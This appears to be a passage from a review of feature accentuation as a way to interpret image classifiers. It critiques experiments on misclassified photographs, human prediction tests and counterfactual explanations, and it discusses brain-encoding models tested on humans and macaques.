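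The test also covered only correctly labeled photographs and class scores. People most need explanations for mislabeled photographs and for neurons inside the network, where it is less obvious what counts as natural activity.

In another check, the researchers replaced the weights of more and more layers with random numbers and accentuated a photograph of a junco, a small bird, toward four bird classes. With the trained network, the program drew the intended birds. As the researchers randomized layers, the changes no longer matched the intended classes, and eventually the picture stopped changing. The method therefore depends on what the network has learned, as it should. But the researchers kept λ at 0.1 throughout, and the right value varies from network to network, so the unchanged pictures may only mean that λ was too high for the randomized weights.

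### Misclassified photographs

Accentuating a wrong label can suggest what led to it. GoogLeNet labeled a photograph of a barber shop as a truck. When the researchers accentuated the "truck" score, the folds of a curtain came to look like the side of a truck. In a photograph of archery that the network had labeled "chainsaw", arrows with orange tips turned into the handle and their gray shafts into the blade.

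Both explanations are plausible, and a heatmap alone would not have suggested them. But the examples were selected, and the researchers do not report changing the suspected objects and measuring the score again. If the curtain led the network to detect a truck, covering it should lower the "truck" score much more than covering another area of the same size. For the archery photograph, one could recolor the orange tips and see whether "chainsaw" is still the top label.

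### Can people predict the network better?

The researchers also tested whether accentuated photographs help people predict activations. Borowski and colleagues had found that real photographs were more useful for this than images synthesized from noise. But the photograph that activates a neuron most may activate it for a different reason than the photograph someone wants to explain. The new experiment concentrated on such cases.

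It used 50 randomly chosen neurons from layer mixed4e of GoogLeNet, with one question for each. The researchers set up a question as follows:

1. They found the image patch that activated the neuron most. This was the "dataset example".
2. From the 1,000 strongest of 2.45 million recorded activations, they picked the patch that differed most from the dataset example in the layer's overall activity. This was the patch to explain.
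3. They accentuated this second patch for 100 steps.
4. They chose two new patches that were about equally similar to it in the layer's activity. One activated the neuron strongly and the other not at all.

Participants had to say which of the two new patches activated the neuron more. One group saw the accentuated patch as an explanation, another saw the dataset example, and the third saw no explanation. Guessing would be right half the time.

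| Explanation | Average accuracy | Standard error | Neurons for which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 5.05 points | 17 |
| Dataset example | 55.9% | 5.04 points | 14 |
| Accentuated patch | 58.4% | 4.98 points | 22 |

The paper reports that accentuation led to better predictions on average, with p = .021 in a two-sample t-test. The context suggests a comparison with dataset examples, but neither the main text nor the appendix names the two groups.

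This p-value does not match the errors in the table for either comparison. Accentuation is 2.5 points ahead of dataset examples, and the standard error of the difference is √(4.98² + 5.04²), or about 7.1 points, which would give a p-value of about .72. Its lead over no explanation is 8.1 points, with nearly the same standard error, which would give a p-value of about .26.

The reported value may instead come from comparing participants. If about 98 people per group each answered all 50 questions, each group's average would have a chance error of only about 0.7 points, and a lead of 2.5 points could have a p-value near .02. But such a test would show only that people did better on these 50 questions, not that accentuation helps with other neurons, which is the more useful claim. The appendix gives group sizes of 98, 97 and 98, which add up to 293, but states a total of 298.

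The description does not make clear whether the other two groups saw the original patch. If they did not, the first group may have benefited from seeing a relevant patch, accentuated or not. A fourth group that saw the unaltered patch as its explanation would settle this. The experiment gives weak evidence that accentuation helps, and almost none that it helps more than a well-chosen photograph.

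### What would have to change?

A visual counterfactual explanation shows how a photograph would have to change for the network to assign it to another class. A program can look for one by maximizing

log p(y | x) − λ d(x, x₀)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to the new class y, and d is some measure of distance from the photograph. This closely resembles accentuation of a class score, and the same picture can sometimes serve both purposes.

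The school bus is misleading, though, as an account of what the network detected in the iguana, but reasonable as an account of how the iguana would have to change to become a school bus. A counterfactual also has a natural stopping point, since the user can check whether the label has changed. A neuron inside the network has no equivalent, because its activation has no obvious threshold.

The two methods can complement each other when a network mislabels a photograph. For the archery photograph, accentuating "chainsaw" exaggerates what may have led to the wrong label. A counterfactual could show the smallest change that leads to the correct label, perhaps just different tips on the arrows.

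According to *Feature Accentuation*, earlier programs produced convincing counterfactuals only with adversarially trained networks or with help from an image generator. A diffusion model is such a generator, and a classifier can steer each of its noise-removing steps toward a class:

∇ₓ log p(x | y) = ∇ₓ log p(x) + ∇ₓ log p(y | x)

The diffusion model estimates the first term on the right, which makes the picture more like a natural image. The classifier provides the second term, which makes the picture more like the chosen class.

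The finished picture looks realistic even when the classifier's own gradient looks like noise, but the first term can add details that do not come from the classifier. Suppose a classifier recognizes zebras only by their stripes. Its gradient puts stripes on a horse, and the diffusion model, which has learned what zebras look like, adds a short upright mane and dry grass. A viewer would probably conclude that the classifier uses the mane. A researcher could check this by restoring the original mane, leaving the stripes, and measuring the "zebra" score again.

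Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, show that a network can label a picture differently from people even when the picture is readable. They used the image generator BigGAN to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of adversarially trained classifiers labeled differently, such as "lion" and "race car". Earlier researchers had made such pictures by optimizing the pixels directly, and the results were often unrecognizable to people. People mostly agreed on what the BigGAN pictures showed. When participants chose between the two labels for each picture, the majority choice of the others predicted a person's answer 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time.

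On pictures made so that two classifiers would disagree, none of the four classifiers predicted people's answers clearly better than the rest. Their success rates ranged from 48.6 to 51.3 percent. Whenever two classifiers choose opposite labels, exactly one of them matches the person's choice, so the average has to be 50 percent and only the differences between classifiers are informative.

A fairer comparison uses 17 other adversarially trained classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. What a viewer sees in a realistic picture can therefore differ from what the network detects, even if the picture was made with an adversarially trained classifier.

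### Accentuating for a model of the brain

Neuroscientists use accentuation to study models that predict brain activity. To build such a model, they show someone many photographs, record the responses of a brain area, and run the same photographs through an artificial network. Linear regression then finds the weighted combination of the network's activations that best predicts the recorded responses. A program can accentuate this combination in a photograph as it would any other feature.

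In an early demonstration, *Interpreting distributed population codes with feature-accentuated visual encoding models* (Prince, Hamblin and colleagues, 2024) used brain scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of recordings made while people looked at photographs. It linked activity in face-selective areas to the people in a photograph, and activity in scene-selective areas to the surroundings.

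Prince, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting visual population codes with brain-guided feature accentuation*, fitted models for two people in the dataset, using 500 photographs for each and a late layer of AlexNet. One test photograph showed several people in a room. Accentuating it for the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, made the faces highly exaggerated and hardly changed the background. Accentuating it for the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes, made the people disappear and the walls and other straight-edged structures stand out more.

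The team also accentuated 50 photographs using the first person's model and ran them through the second person's. Predicted activity rose for the photographs meant to raise it and fell for those meant to lower it. The researchers call this unsurprising, since the two people's models resembled each other. They then tried to raise the response of one scene-selective area while lowering that of another whose model was very similar. This worked on average, but the effect was small. All these results are predictions, and the researchers said the next step was to scan people while they look at the accentuated photographs.

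*Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* describes a 2023 experiment in which people looked at images chosen or generated to activate particular brain areas. Their measured responses agreed well with the intended ones. The experiment did not test accentuation, because the images were either unaltered photographs or pictures from a generator.

### Tests on macaques

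In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed accentuated photographs to two macaques and recorded from their inferior temporal cortex, a brain region that responds to complex objects. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, and both predicted the responses to ordinary photographs about equally well.

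For each of the five most reliable recording sites, the researchers took ten photographs and made 11 versions of each. The versions should have raised or lowered the site's activity in even steps. They showed these pictures to the same monkey the next day and calculated the correlation between the intended and measured responses:

| | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
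| First macaque | 0.470 | 0.855 |
| Second macaque | 0.308 | 0.711 |

The adversarially trained network's pictures emphasized the outlines of faces, while the standard network's emphasized textures such as hair and fur. The team also made pictures for which one network predicted strong activity and the other weak activity. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the measurements.

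Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports a larger version of the experiment with five macaques, three visual areas and ten networks, including vision transformers. Most networks predicted responses to natural photographs about equally well, but their accentuated photographs differed greatly. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet and of a transformer controlled the neurons best, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which Prince, Wang and others also found stronger control with adversarially trained networks.

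*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* offers an explanation, based on a simplified linear model, of how a network can predict neurons well but control them badly. In an invented example, pictures contain only a coarse pattern and a fine one. In photographs, the two vary independently, and the coarse pattern has a variance of 100 while the fine one has a variance of 0.01. A real neuron responds only to the coarse pattern, with a weight of 1. A model correctly gives the coarse pattern a weight of 1 but wrongly gives the fine one a weight of 5.

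On photographs, the model's predictions correlate with the neuron's responses at more than 0.99, because the fine pattern hardly varies. But a program that follows the model's gradient changes the fine pattern five times as much as the coarse one. After a step of length 1, the model predicts an increase of about 5.1, while the neuron's response rises by only about 0.2.

The example fits two other findings that the theory addresses. First, networks that fail to control neurons tend to add fine detail that has little effect on the neurons. Second, some of these networks can still predict which pictures from other networks will work. The model in the example could do the same if another program changed only the coarse pattern.

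These experiments test whether a network resembles a brain, which is a different question from whether accentuation reveals what a network does. If a standard ResNet-50 relies on the texture of fur, a picture full of fur accurately shows what that network relies on, even if the picture has little effect on a monkey. The experiments still matter for inspecting networks because they show that two networks can respond almost identically to ordinary photographs and yet rely on different features, which accentuated photographs can make visible.

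However, a change to a photograph can affect a brain without being visible. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) strongly raised the activity of chosen sites in macaque brains with changes to photographs that were nearly imperceptible to people. One site responded to the original photographs with 54 to 294 spikes per second, and to the altered ones with an average of 514. An invisible change may therefore act on features that an artificial network and a brain share.

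In their experiment, the program also tried to confine the change by raising activity at the target site without affecting the other recorded sites in the same region. This replaced the constraint that kept an early layer close to its original activity. The program had to compute a new change for each photograph because the model predicted that adding one fixed pattern to all of them would have no overall effect.

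When the researchers targeted combinations of ten sites, activity rose in the intended direction by an average of 2.7 times its normal spread. The program had limited unintended change to at most 0.5 on the same scale in the model used to design the pictures, but in the monkeys it was about 1.1 for single photographs.
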